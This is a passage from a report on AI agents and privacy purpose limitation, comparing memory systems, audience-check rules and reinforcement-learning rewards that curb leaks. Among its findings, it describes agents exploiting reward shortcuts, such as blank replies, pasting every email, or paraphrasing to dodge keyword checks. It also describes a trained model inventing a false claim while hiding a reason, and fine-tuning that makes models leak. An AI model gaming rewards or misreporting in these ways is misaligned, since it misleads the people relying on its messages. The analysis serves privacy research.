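Goel and colleagues ran the comparison of memory systems mentioned at the start of this section. They varied the memory system while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote messages for 729 tasks, and judges counted the private and permitted details in each message.

| Memory system | Private details revealed | Permitted details included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
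|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history pasted into the prompt | 50.8% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall rule | 16.7% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The last column shows that an agent with no memory wrote more messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than an agent with any of the five memory systems, until the researchers added a rule about recall. Under that rule, a second model checks each memory that the search finds and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it.

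The rule reduced MilaMem's leaks from 35.3% to 16.7%, while helpful messages fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. The larger drop in leaks, from 51% to 17%, is between two different memory systems, so the rule accounts for only part of it. Even without the rule, MilaMem leaked less than the others, partly because it supplied less information of any kind. Giving up some helpfulness for fewer leaks still seems worthwhile for most users, though the figures come from a single run of each system.

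The rule accepts or rejects whole memories. If the assistant has saved the colleague's treatment and her Thursday schedule in one sentence, it must recall both or neither, even though it needs only the schedule to write a considerate staffing plan. Goel and colleagues suggest that future versions could remove one fact from a memory and pass on the rest.

The colleague might prefer the assistant to forget. However, MilaMem carried out only 47 of 100 requests to delete a fact, Letta 19, and the other three systems none, partly because some of the systems, as the researchers had connected them, could not act on an ordinary spoken request. Even when MilaMem succeeds, it only hides the memory from searches and keeps a copy in its log. No system made more than 3.7% of corrections properly.

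Preventing the agent from saving forbidden information worked better. The researchers gave MilaMem rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", and it later recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts. Before, it could potentially recall all of them. It also lost about 15.5% of the facts it was allowed to keep. The software that runs a workflow can also limit what the agent writes to memory.

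### One store or many

The AEPD contrasts two extreme ways of organising an agent's memory. A company could put everything into one large store and let the agent decide what to use at any moment, or it could keep a separate store for each processing activity, divided by case and then by user. Companies can also choose something in between.

If the company kept separate memory stores for scheduling and staffing, the colleague's remark would stay in the scheduling store. The assistant could still avoid Thursdays when it arranges meetings, but it would draft the staffing plan without using the remark. If the company also divided the scheduling store by case, the assistant might forget to avoid Thursdays once it had moved the first meeting. It would then propose another Thursday, and she would have to explain again.

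The AEPD also suggests separating the user's memory from the organisation's, so that the user's memory doesn't affect certain actions, such as final decisions. For the staffing plan, a company could let the assistant remember whatever helps the user with everyday work, but bar it from consulting those memories when it assigns projects. The AEPD adds that turning memory off is different from telling an agent in a prompt to ignore what it remembers. It also recommends strict retention periods, which here might mean deleting the remark once summer arrives.

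Dividing the memory is of limited use if the assistant can open the mailbox again. Logs can also undo the separation. The AEPD points out that one language model may serve many processing activities and record the prompts from all of them, which puts the separated data back in one place.

Hannoon and colleagues separated memories much less strictly, leaving them all in the prompt but grouping them under headings such as health, employment and schedule. The version that worked best let models add their own headings. Across seven models, it reduced the average failure rate on Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of unrelated memories by 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. Models also missed useful memories slightly less often, in 20.7% of tests instead of 23.3%.

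That improvement is easy to make but small. Telling models to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary cut the failure rate to 28.1%, but the models then missed useful memories in 31.6% of tests. Headings also describe what a memory is about, not why someone shared it. The colleague's remark could go under "health" or "schedule", and an assistant drafting a staffing plan would have good reason to look under "schedule".

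A company can lose a lot of personalisation by making its agent's memory searches stricter. When Hannoon and colleagues recalled only the memories that closely resembled the question, failures fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but models missed useful memories in 71.3% of tests. Pulipaka and colleagues used an even stricter threshold, which eliminated the failures but made models miss useful memories 97% of the time. When they had another model choose the memories instead, failures fell from 50% to 31%, and missed memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

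### Checking the audience first

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement at all. The system labels each memory with the people who were present when it was recorded. Before it gives a memory to the model, it checks that everyone in the current conversation was in that original audience:

V ⊆ A

Here V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and A is the memory's audience. If the system can't tell who is present, it recalls only public information.

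The audience of the colleague's email is the user and the colleague. If the manager joins a chat with the user and the assistant, the chat includes someone outside that audience, so the system withholds the memory from the model. The model therefore can't leak the chemotherapy from memory.

Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden fact reached the model in any of them. As Liu acknowledges, that result follows from how the rule works, so it mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly.

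The letter to the manager is harder to handle than the chat. If the user privately asks the assistant to draft it, the user is the only person in the conversation, so the rule allows the assistant to use the memory even though the letter is for the manager. A developer could fix this by counting the manager as present, but that would extend Liu's rule, which takes V from the conversation's participants and doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards.

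The rule also blocks some harmless sharing, which Liu accepts to keep it simple. Suppose the colleague tells the user about her treatment in one conversation, and the manager, who has heard about it from her, discusses it with the user in another. When all three later talk together, the system withholds both memories, although everyone already knows. The rule does give some protection against secrets being inferred from combined facts, because people who were present for every private clue could have worked out the secret themselves. MemJoin-style inference is more of a problem when a system merges clues from different conversations into one summary, and Liu's system withholds such summaries from everyone except the agent's owner.

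None of this stops the system from using the colleague's illness in the staffing plan. The user was in the original audience and is the only person who sees the plan, so recalling the illness follows the rule. To prevent this use, the system would need to store the purpose as well as the audience, perhaps as a note saying "to plan meetings, until the summer". The AEPD already recommends labelling data with its conditions of use. A program can check a list of names to see whether the manager was in a conversation, but a person or model has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4) to decide whether planning next year's staffing is close enough to planning meetings.

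## Can training teach an agent to respect the purpose?

Training can make a model leak much less information, and the better methods do this without making it much less useful. But these methods mostly teach a model what to leave out of a message to a particular reader, and none trains it to consider why somebody shared a fact. They would probably improve the letter to the manager but leave the staffing plan much the same. Nearly all the evidence is again about disclosure, though two of the experiments are somewhat relevant to how a model uses information.

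### Silence and oversharing

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same task, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the scoring criteria.

Suppose a developer scores the letter to the manager only on whether it leaves out the colleague's illness. A blank letter or a refusal would get a perfect score. If the developer instead scores only how fully the letter explains the delay, the agent's surest way to score high is to paste in every email about the project, including the colleague's. Both shortcuts are easier to learn than explaining the delay without revealing her illness.

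Instructions have a similar weakness. According to the abstract Schneier quotes, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. A training score can at least include both leaks and omissions, but someone has to decide how many missing facts are as bad as one leaked diagnosis.

### Rewarding the right words

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CI-RL, which counts both in the simplest possible way. Lan's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method in full.

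GPT-4 wrote the training data. Each example began with a random choice of medium (email or chat), field (such as healthcare or hospitality) and transmission principle (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). GPT-4 turned these into a task, a list of facts the task requires and a list of facts the message should leave out. It then made up the names, dates and old conversations. In one example, Sophia wants to book a restaurant for a party. The message needs her name, the date and the number of guests, but the model can also see a bank reference for her loan and notes about her diabetes. The set had 729 examples, 590 of them for training.

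The model first has to reason about each fact, calling it necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and then write the message. A response in the wrong format scores −1. Any other response scores

R = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords)

The keywords are short strings that GPT-4 picked as likely to appear whenever a message discloses the fact. For the letter to the manager, the required keywords might be "14 May" and "supplier", and the restricted ones "chemotherapy" and "Thursdays".

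| Letter | Required | Restricted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivery moves to 14 May because the supplier was late." | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1 |
| The same, plus "Our colleague's chemotherapy also cost us some time." | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Every email about the project, pasted in | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0 |
| A blank letter | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 |
| The first letter, plus "Our colleague is also being treated for cancer." | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1 |

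The reward deals with both shortcuts, since the blank letter and the pasted emails score nothing. But the last letter reveals to the manager that the colleague has cancer and still gets full marks, because it uses neither restricted word. A letter with "the middle of May" in place of the date loses half a point, even though the paraphrase is harmless.

Tamber and colleagues checked the training data and found further faults. In 37 of the 729 examples, the required and restricted text overlap. One hotel booking lists "250 attendees" as both. It has three required keywords and two restricted ones, so mentioning the attendees would add 1/3 to the score and subtract 1/2. The model would learn to leave out the number of attendees, which the hotel needs to know. About a tenth of the restricted keywords, such as "john" and "202", have four characters or fewer and may match unrelated text.

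CI-RL still works surprisingly well. On held-out test examples, the share of responses that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 37.5% to 50.0%, though it included all the required facts slightly less often after training. This test uses the same kind of keyword matching as the reward, so it would count the cancer letter as a success. But paraphrase can't explain the whole improvement, because leaks also fell in the scenarios by Shao and colleagues, where a model judges what each message reveals.

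Lan's thesis also shows how one model's answer changed during training. The task was to email the user's family about their friend Charlie's new job. At the start of training, the model's email included the fact that Charlie had left his old job because of the long hours. After 2,400 training steps, the email included only the new job and the employer. The model's reasoning about Charlie's salary now included the fact that he had not agreed to share it.

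One way to catch paraphrases is to score what a reader could work out from a message. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, do this for agents that bargain or file complaints on someone's behalf. A second model plays the other party. It sees only the conversation and lists the private facts it can infer, and a judge compares its list with the real ones. The reward is

R = U − 0.5L

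where U is how useful the reply was and L is the share of private information that the other party could recover, weighted by how damaging each fact is. A manager who read the cancer letter would easily infer the illness, so it would no longer get full marks. After this training, 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less per reply in single exchanges.

The weight matters a good deal, though. At 0.5, the reward penalizes telling the manager about the cancer about as much as writing a slightly unhelpful letter. Suppose the illness has a severity of 3 and the colleague's Thursdays a severity of 1. A letter that reveals only the illness has L = 3/4, so if it is otherwise perfect it scores 1 − 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.625. A letter that reveals neither but has a usefulness of 0.67 scores 0.67.

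### Making discretion a condition

In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that any reward that adds usefulness and subtracts leaks encourages an agent to accept some leaks in exchange for being more useful. In their method, a response that leaks anything gets a negative score, and usefulness raises the score only if the response leaks nothing.

They split the job of writing a message between three agents. A generator writes a draft, a verifier points out privacy problems, and a refiner writes the final version. To collect training data, each agent produces four versions of its part for every version it receives, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 final messages per scenario. With L as the share of sensitive facts that a message leaks and H as its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, the reward is

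R = −min(√L + H² + b₁, 1) if L > 0

R = b₂ + (1 − b₂)H² if L = 0

where b₁ and b₂ are constants that the developer chooses. With b₁ at 0, a useless letter that leaks one of two sensitive facts scores −0.71, and an otherwise perfect letter with the same leak scores −1. It seems odd to punish the better letter more, but the aim is to stop the model from learning that a leak can pay for itself.

Cheng and colleagues score an earlier agent's contribution by averaging the scores of the final messages that came from it. They then sort the contributions into good and bad, pair each good one with each bad one, and fine-tune the verifier and refiner to make the good ones more likely relative to the bad ones. The fine-tuning method, direct preference optimisation, needs no further scoring once the pairs are made.

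A final message counts as good if it scores 0.5 or more. A blank message leaks nothing and scores b₂, which was at most 0.45, so it never counts as good. The value of b₂ also determines how helpful a message that leaks nothing must be to count as good. The second column shows these thresholds, calculated from the formula, on the judge's four-level helpfulness scale (0 to 3). The other columns show results for Llama-3.1-8B on 99 scenarios not used in training.

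| b₂ | Lowest helpfulness that counts as good | Leak rate | Average helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| 0 | 3 | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9.6% | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 6.3% | 0.74 |

Training made the model much more helpful when only excellent messages counted as good, but it also leaked more than before. When barely adequate messages counted too, leaks fell by about a third and helpfulness still rose a little. Training improved the trade-off between helpfulness and leaking but did not eliminate it.

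In Cheng and colleagues' study, training reduced Mistral-7B's leak rate from 20.0% to 11.4%, or 8.6 points. Their headline reduction of 12.32 points is larger because it compares the trained model with a different privacy system, which uses separate checking agents and leaked more than the untrained model did. In 46.5% of the scenarios, the trained model still leaked at least once in ten attempts.

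The training scenarios and their lists of sensitive facts came from Shao and colleagues, so they include mistakes such as listing a patient's free times as something the fertility clinic should not learn. The training rule penalizes sharing any listed fact, so a wrong entry like this one makes the correct email score worse than a blank one.

### One model, two teachers

*It Takes Two*, by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, begins with a definition that goes beyond disclosure. For a task T, let A be the facts the model may use and D the facts it should ignore. Ideally,

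π(answer | A, D, T) = π(answer | A, T)

where π is the probability that the model gives each possible answer. In other words, the answers should be just as they would be if the model had never seen D.

This definition comes closer to purpose limitation than anything else in these training methods, because it covers how a fact affects the answer as well as whether the answer mentions it. If the colleague's chemotherapy were in D for the staffing task, the assistant would have to staff the project as though she had never mentioned it.

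Training a model directly on this condition worked badly. The model disclosed fewer restricted facts, but it also left out many more of the required ones. The researchers think this is because removing the forbidden facts doesn't show the model what to do with the rest.

So they used two teachers, which are both the same model as the student with some extra notes. Before training, the model writes a short explanation of why each permitted fact belongs in the message and why each restricted fact doesn't. One teacher reads the first set of explanations, and the other reads the second. The student writes a message without any notes, and at each word the training compares its probabilities with those of both teachers. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

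λ · KL(student ‖ permitting teacher) + (1 − λ) · KL(student ‖ restricting teacher)

KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets the balance between the teachers. With λ at 0.5, the student's optimal probability for each word is the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities for all words add up to 1.

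Suppose the letter has reached "The project is late because of". The numbers here are invented.

| Next words | Permitting teacher | Restricting teacher | Target for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| the supplier | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| her treatment | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| some delays | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

A plain average would give "her treatment" a probability of about 0.16. When the probabilities are multiplied instead, a low probability from either teacher can nearly rule out a word, so the student learns to give more probability to words that both teachers rate as likely.

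When trained with only the restricting teacher, the student revealed fewer restricted facts but left out more of what the task needed. Training with only the permitting teacher had the opposite effect. Training with both raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that included everything required and nothing restricted from 26.0% to 57.3% on Lan and colleagues' test, while CI-RL barely changed it. The two-teacher method scored highest on this measure for all seven models, although CI-RL withheld restricted facts more reliably on two of them.

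The explanations also mattered. When the teachers received only lists of permitted and restricted facts, Qwen3-4B reached 45.2%. This is encouraging for purpose limitation, which depends more on reasons than on lists.

The researchers also measured how far the restricted facts shifted the probabilities in one model's answers. The shift was smallest after two-teacher training, so the training seems to have reduced the facts' influence as well as how often the model mentioned them. But the tests used Lan and colleagues' email and chat tasks, where the restricted facts were mostly of little use. A model that ignores Sophia's diabetes when it books a table may still consider an illness when it plans who will be available next year. The tests also covered only final answers, not what the agent might do with the facts in tool calls or memory.

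### Learning from people's judgements

All these methods rely on lists that a model wrote. Tamber and colleagues instead based their reward on the human annotations they had collected, including people's written reasons.

During training, the model writes four new responses to a scenario. A judge compares all six pairs of responses and scores each pair from −2 to +2. It judges each pair in both orders and averages the two scores, because models often favour whichever response comes first. The judge is an unchanged copy of the model that the training started from, but it can read the annotators' comments on that scenario. It is instructed to treat the comments as guidance, since annotators can be wrong.

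Each response's reward is its average score against the other three. Very short responses lose up to 4 points, with the penalty starting below half the average word count of the two responses the annotators saw. The training then subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one, so a response counts as good only if its reward is above that average.

Suppose the assistant writes four letters to the manager. Letter A gives the new date and blames the supplier, B adds a mention of the chemotherapy, C adds only that someone on the team has health problems, and D says "The project will be late, sorry about that." The annotators' responses averaged 80 words, so the penalty starts below 40 words. D has 8 words, so it loses 4 × (40 − 8)/40 = 3.2 points.

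| Letter | Scores against the other three | Average | After the length penalty | Minus the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +1, +1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| B | −2, −1, −1 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| C | −1, +1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| D | −1, +1, 0 | 0 | −3.20 | −2.40 |

Without the penalty, D would score higher than B and the same as C, and the model could learn to write curt letters. The penalty prevents that, but it also lowers the group average, so B counts as less bad and C counts as good despite hinting at health problems. This side effect depends on what else is in the group, so it should matter less over many groups.

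Tamber and colleagues also tried a more conventional method. They trained a separate reward model to predict the annotators' preferences and leak labels, and it then scored new responses without using any annotations. The table shows how often two small models, given an ordinary prompt, leaked, omitted something or did neither on the 200 test scenarios.

| Model and training | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
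|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, untrained | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| With CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| With the trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| With the judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| With CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| With the trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| With the judge that reads annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |

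The judge that read annotations produced the most clean responses for both models. For Nemotron, it halved the leak rate and slightly reduced omissions. Qwen3-8B left out more than before, but less than with the other rewards.

The trained reward model cut Nemotron's leaks the most and raised its omissions the most. The likely reason is that the researchers had not trained it on the omission labels, because annotators marked omissions too rarely to provide a reliable signal. Its training covered omissions only indirectly, through people's overall preferences, and the agent learned to withhold. The other judge, an untrained model, also relied heavily on the annotations. When it judged responses without them, training made the agent worse.

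The comparison with CI-RL is a little unfair because Tamber and colleagues trained the CI-RL versions on Lan and colleagues' simpler examples, which involve no tools, but trained their own versions on scenarios like those in the test. Some of the difference between 21.9% and 32.6% may therefore come from the data rather than the reward. Both results are far below the 63.2% clean responses from GPT-5.5, which had no such training that we know of. Nobody has published results for these methods on a model of that size, where there may be less room for improvement.

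Clean responses can also have faults that neither rate measures. In the case of the worker under police protection, the trained Nemotron told the head of personnel that the worker was out "for a personal reason requiring immediate attention", which is suitably vague, but added that his absence was "non-disruptive", which it seems to have made up. A model that learns to leave out the real reason may learn to replace it with something false, and a score for leaks and omissions won't discourage that.

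### Legal rules and private reasoning

The law is another possible source of rewards. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that most protections look for sensitive patterns and overlook established privacy and safety standards. They treat privacy and safety questions as legal compliance problems and use reinforcement learning to improve how models reason about them.

A reward like this could in principle include the compatibility test, which would make it the most direct way to teach purpose limitation. But Cheng and colleagues object that Context Reasoner teaches models to reason about norms, not to act on them. This gap is serious because models often answer questions about privacy correctly and then leak private information anyway. The compatibility test would also be hard to score, since few disputes about AI agents have a settled answer that developers could grade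 responses against.

Many models now reason in text before they answer, and that text can contain private details and reach outsiders by accident. In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models to follow instructions, such as to leave certain things out, in their reasoning as well as in their answers. They used separate small sets of added weights for the reasoning and for the answer. Scores on two privacy benchmarks rose by up to 51.9 percentage points, although some models became less useful.

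This protects the colleague if somebody else reads the reasoning. It wouldn't necessarily stop her chemotherapy from affecting the staffing plan, because a model can use the information without mentioning it in its reasoning. It could even make the misuse harder to find, because a reviewer checking why she isn't on the largest project would see no mention of her illness.

### Recipient, sensitivity or purpose?

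Lan and colleagues prompt the model to consider whether sharing a fact fits the norms of the context, including its purpose. But this is the purpose of the message the model is about to write, such as booking a hotel room. None of the three principles in their data concerns why someone originally shared a fact. The examples about consent come closest, since they involve a third person who hasn't agreed to the disclosure, but they make up only 100 of the 729 examples.

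A model could probably do well in all of this training by following a simpler rule of leaving out anything personal that the reader doesn't need. That is a good rule, and it often gives the same answer as purpose limitation. For example, a landlord doesn't need to know about a suspended nursing licence, whatever the user's reason for telling the assistant about it. The two rules give different answers when the fact would be useful for the new task, as the colleague's illness is for the staffing plan.

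The plan would pass under most of these rewards. A list of names and dates would contain no restricted keyword for CI-RL to detect, and PrivAct's judge would find no leak. Annotators comparing two plans would see nothing private in either, and might well prefer the one that avoids giving a big project to someone who could be away. Huang and colleagues expressly allow an agent to use all of the user's private information for the task, as long as it doesn't give the other party an advantage.

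The two-teacher method could reject the plan only if somebody had already listed the illness as restricted for staffing. Its lists also classify facts, while the compatibility test applies to how facts are used. The assistant may reasonably use "she can't do Thursdays until the summer" to schedule client visits on other days, but it shouldn't use the same fact to keep her off the project for a year. The lists can't capture this difference because an entry can't be both permitted and restricted for the same task.

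So the methods teach models about recipients, sensitivity and relevance, but not purpose limitation. What they teach is still useful, and may be most of what an office needs day to day.

### What a training example would need

Huang and colleagues use a second reward that comes closer, because it scores a decision instead of a message. In these tasks, an agent has to choose between options, such as investments, after reading both sound evidence and material meant to manipulate it, such as fake endorsements. The researchers work out the right choice from the sound evidence alone. The reward is

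R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F

where D is 1 if the agent makes that choice and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the share of its stated reasons that the sound evidence supports. A right choice with good reasons scores 1, a right choice with bad reasons scores 0.5, and a wrong choice scores −0.5 at best. Across the three models they trained, the accuracy of decisions rose by up to 29 percentage points.

A developer could adapt this by working out the right staffing plan without the colleague's remark, then rewarding the assistant for reaching the same plan with the remark in the mailbox. However, an agent should ignore a fake endorsement because it is worthless as evidence, whereas the remark about chemotherapy is true and may well help predict who will be available. The assistant would have to learn to ignore good evidence because of how it was obtained, which is a rather unusual requirement for a model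 otherwise trained to use everything it knows.

An agent is unlikely to learn to respect the purpose for which information was shared from only one kind of example. Its training set would need to include the same fact in several situations that call for different behaviour.

| What the colleague wrote | Later task | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| She can't do Thursdays until the summer because of chemotherapy | Arrange another meeting in May | Avoid Thursdays |
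| The same | Staff next year's largest project | Choose people as if she weren't ill, but keep client visits off Thursdays until the summer |
| The same, and asks the user to bear it in mind for next year's staffing | Staff next year's largest project | Take her treatment into account |
| She can't do Thursdays until the summer, with no reason given | Staff next year's largest project | Make the same choice as in the second row |

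The second and third rows differ only in why she shared the fact, so a model that avoids all medical information will fail one of them. The set should also include ordinary facts that an agent could misuse, such as a colleague's remark that she leaves at four on Tuesdays to coach football, so that the model doesn't learn to judge by how sensitive a fact is instead of why it was shared.

These examples are hard to score because one plan rarely shows whether the illness affected it. A developer could penalise the difference between plans written with and without knowledge of the illness, but that needs many plans, and CI-RL generates only 16 responses per task. Suppose, as before, that the assistant left her off 35% of the time when it knew about the illness and 20% when it didn't. With two groups of 16, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the 15-point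 difference. Training could average out this noise over thousands of examples. Alternatively, it could compare the model's probabilities directly, as *It Takes Two* does, which detects small influences with fewer samples. That comparison also picks up harmless changes of wording, so it would work best where the assistant chooses from a short list of names.

People would still have to decide which uses are compatible. For the staffing plan, they would need to see the colleague's email and how the plan would hurt her, and some of them should probably be people who have been in her position. They would probably disagree more than Tamber and colleagues' annotators did about leaks, so their reasons would be worth recording too. Written reasons helped both the judge that read annotations and the two teachers. The Article 29 Working Party's examples, such as the bus company and its breathalyser,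 could supply a few cases with official answers.

Finally, the assistant needs to see why the information was shared when it does the later task. Without the colleague's original message, or a note of what the information was for, the second and third rows of the table give the model identical input, so training could not teach it to tell them apart.

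## Does what an agent has learned survive further training and new situations?

An agent can lose much of its discretion when a developer trains it further on data unrelated to privacy, and discretion learned on one set of tasks carries over only partly to others. A company that fine-tunes its assistant on old support chats therefore can't assume that the supplier's privacy test results still apply. The evidence is about disclosure, or models' opinions about disclosure, although one of the training sets comes close to teaching secondary use.

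### Two ways of doing the same office work

*Privacy Collapse* used GPT-4o-mini to write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two answers meant to do the job equally well. In the "helpful" set of answers, the assistant drew freely on the user's mail, files and history, while in the other set it asked before going beyond what the request covered. In one example, a user asks to be reminded of their last appointment. Both answers give the doctor, date and time, but the helpful one also mentions the user's back pain and offers articles about it.

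The researchers fine-tuned six models on each set and tested them on the PrivacyLens scenarios by Shao and colleagues. The table shows how often each model correctly answered whether it could share the sensitive information.

| Model | Before | After the helpful set | After the asking-first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
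| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The researchers report that the helpful set cut accuracy by an average of 70% relative to each model's starting accuracy. On CIMemories, the test of long-term memory, the average drop was only 15%.

The paper reports damage of under 1.5% from the asking-first set, but its scores for the individual models don't support that. Three models changed by about 2% or less, while GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B lost between 14% and 17%. Training an assistant to ask first still did some harm, though much less than training it to take information without asking.

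The 70% figure should also be read with care. The test had one yes-or-no question per scenario, and the right answer was always no. GPT-4o-mini's score of 1.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, means it said yes almost every time. It may have lost its grasp of privacy norms or just become very agreeable. A habit of saying yes can't by itself determine the result of the memory test, which scored written messages, and the drop there was much smaller. Models' answers to yes-or-no questions like these are also a poor guide to what they write.

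The researchers call the helpful data benign. That is a stretch because they asked GPT-4o-mini for a reply that was "seemingly helpful but crosses boundaries", with a note on which norm it broke. The result is still interesting for purpose limitation because training on many answers that reuse information without disclosing it changed what the models said about disclosing other people's secrets. The articles about back pain, for example, go only to the user, who already knows about the pain.

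### Ordinary data does less damage

Real datasets are a fairer test of whether harmless training can hurt. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 3,000 examples from each of several such datasets.

| Training data | Relative drop, GPT-4o-mini | Relative drop, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with the user's demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
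| Customer support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Training on school maths problems caused a drop of only 1.7%, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. The result for code is the strangest, because the data doesn't involve people. The researchers reasonably guess that a model which learns to print every variable also comes to treat private facts as open to share.

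The models trained on emotional and customer support conversations looked fine on standard tests. Their scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a test of common sense held steady or improved. The researchers build this into their definition of privacy collapse, which requires two conditions:

E[ P_tuned(L = 1 | C) − P_base(L = 1 | C) ] > τ

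| Perf(tuned) − Perf(base) | ≤ ε

C is a context that contains sensitive information, such as a mailbox, and L is 1 if the model's response inappropriately discloses some of it. The first line is the condition that fine-tuning raises the probability of a leak, averaged over many contexts, by more than τ. The second is the condition that performance on standard safety and capability tests changes by no more than a small amount ε. If an assistant mentioned a colleague's illness in 20% of letters before fine-tuning and 34% afterwards, the left side of the first line would be 0.14. The definition does not set τ or ε, so anyone using it has to choose how large a rise counts as a collapse.

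The loss is sometimes easier to detect. Choudhari and Singh's *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* studied small models trained as customer support assistants and found that personal details in the training data weakened safety as well as increasing leaks. An ordinary safety test might therefore have alerted a developer to the problem.

### Inside the model

The researchers tested where the change happens in Llama 3 8B, which processes text through 32 layers in turn. For 50 of the scenarios, they worked out which answer would be more likely if the model stopped at each layer. In the original model, neither answer was clearly more likely in the early layers, and refusal became more likely near the end. After training on the helpful set, neither answer was clearly more likely until late in the process, when disclosure became more likely.

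They then compared the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, for discreet and leaky responses:

v = average activity for discreet responses − average activity for leaky responses

This gives a direction that separates the two kinds of response. They calculated it before and after fine-tuning and measured how well the two directions matched:

similarity = (v_before · v_after) / (|v_before| |v_after|)

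A value of 1 means the direction is unchanged, and −1 means it has reversed. A similar direction for common-sense questions stayed nearly the same in every layer. The privacy direction changed sharply from about layer 25 onward and reached −0.75 in the last layer. The researchers conclude that privacy norms are encoded in the late layers and are unusually fragile.

This is suggestive, but it comes from one small model released in 2024. Because the discreet answer to every question was no, the direction may partly represent saying no rather than discretion. Adding scenarios where sharing is fine would help separate the two.

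The researchers used the direction to score each training example by how far it pushed the model towards leaky responses. The worst-scoring examples tended to be conversations in which people described their feelings and the assistant responded in kind, while businesslike exchanges scored well. Removing the worst 10% of the emotional conversations reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Removing a random 10% might have helped a little too, but probably not as much.

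### Do newer models have the same weakness?

Five of the six models are from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, the ones the company offered for fine-tuning at the time. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which studied research agents whose search queries can give away private information. Training Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B to do better at the task made all three leak more, which fits the link Cao and colleagues found between completing tasks and overstepping. A version of the training that also took privacy into account produced agents that succeeded more often and leaked less than those trained only for success, which suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. But these models are small, and they were trained on the same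 kind of task they were tested on, so the results don't show whether unrelated training does damage.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests the effects of unrelated training on a much larger recent model, but not the effects on privacy. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores on open-ended questions for all four models tested, including Qwen3.5-397B. Narrow training can probably still disturb privacy habits in such models too, but this should be tested.

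### Discretion on unfamiliar tests

An agent also faces situations its developer never trained it for. Tamber and colleagues trained small models with a judge that reads human annotations, then tested the models on PrivacyLens and CIMemories, which they had not used in training. The table shows leak rates before and after training.

| Model | Their own test | PrivacyLens | CIMemories |
|---|---|---|---|
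| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | 49.3% → 38.3% | 33.4% → 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% → 41.2% | 57.4% → 55.0% | 44.7% → 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% → 40.8% | 54.0% → 51.9% | 51.0% → 49.6% |

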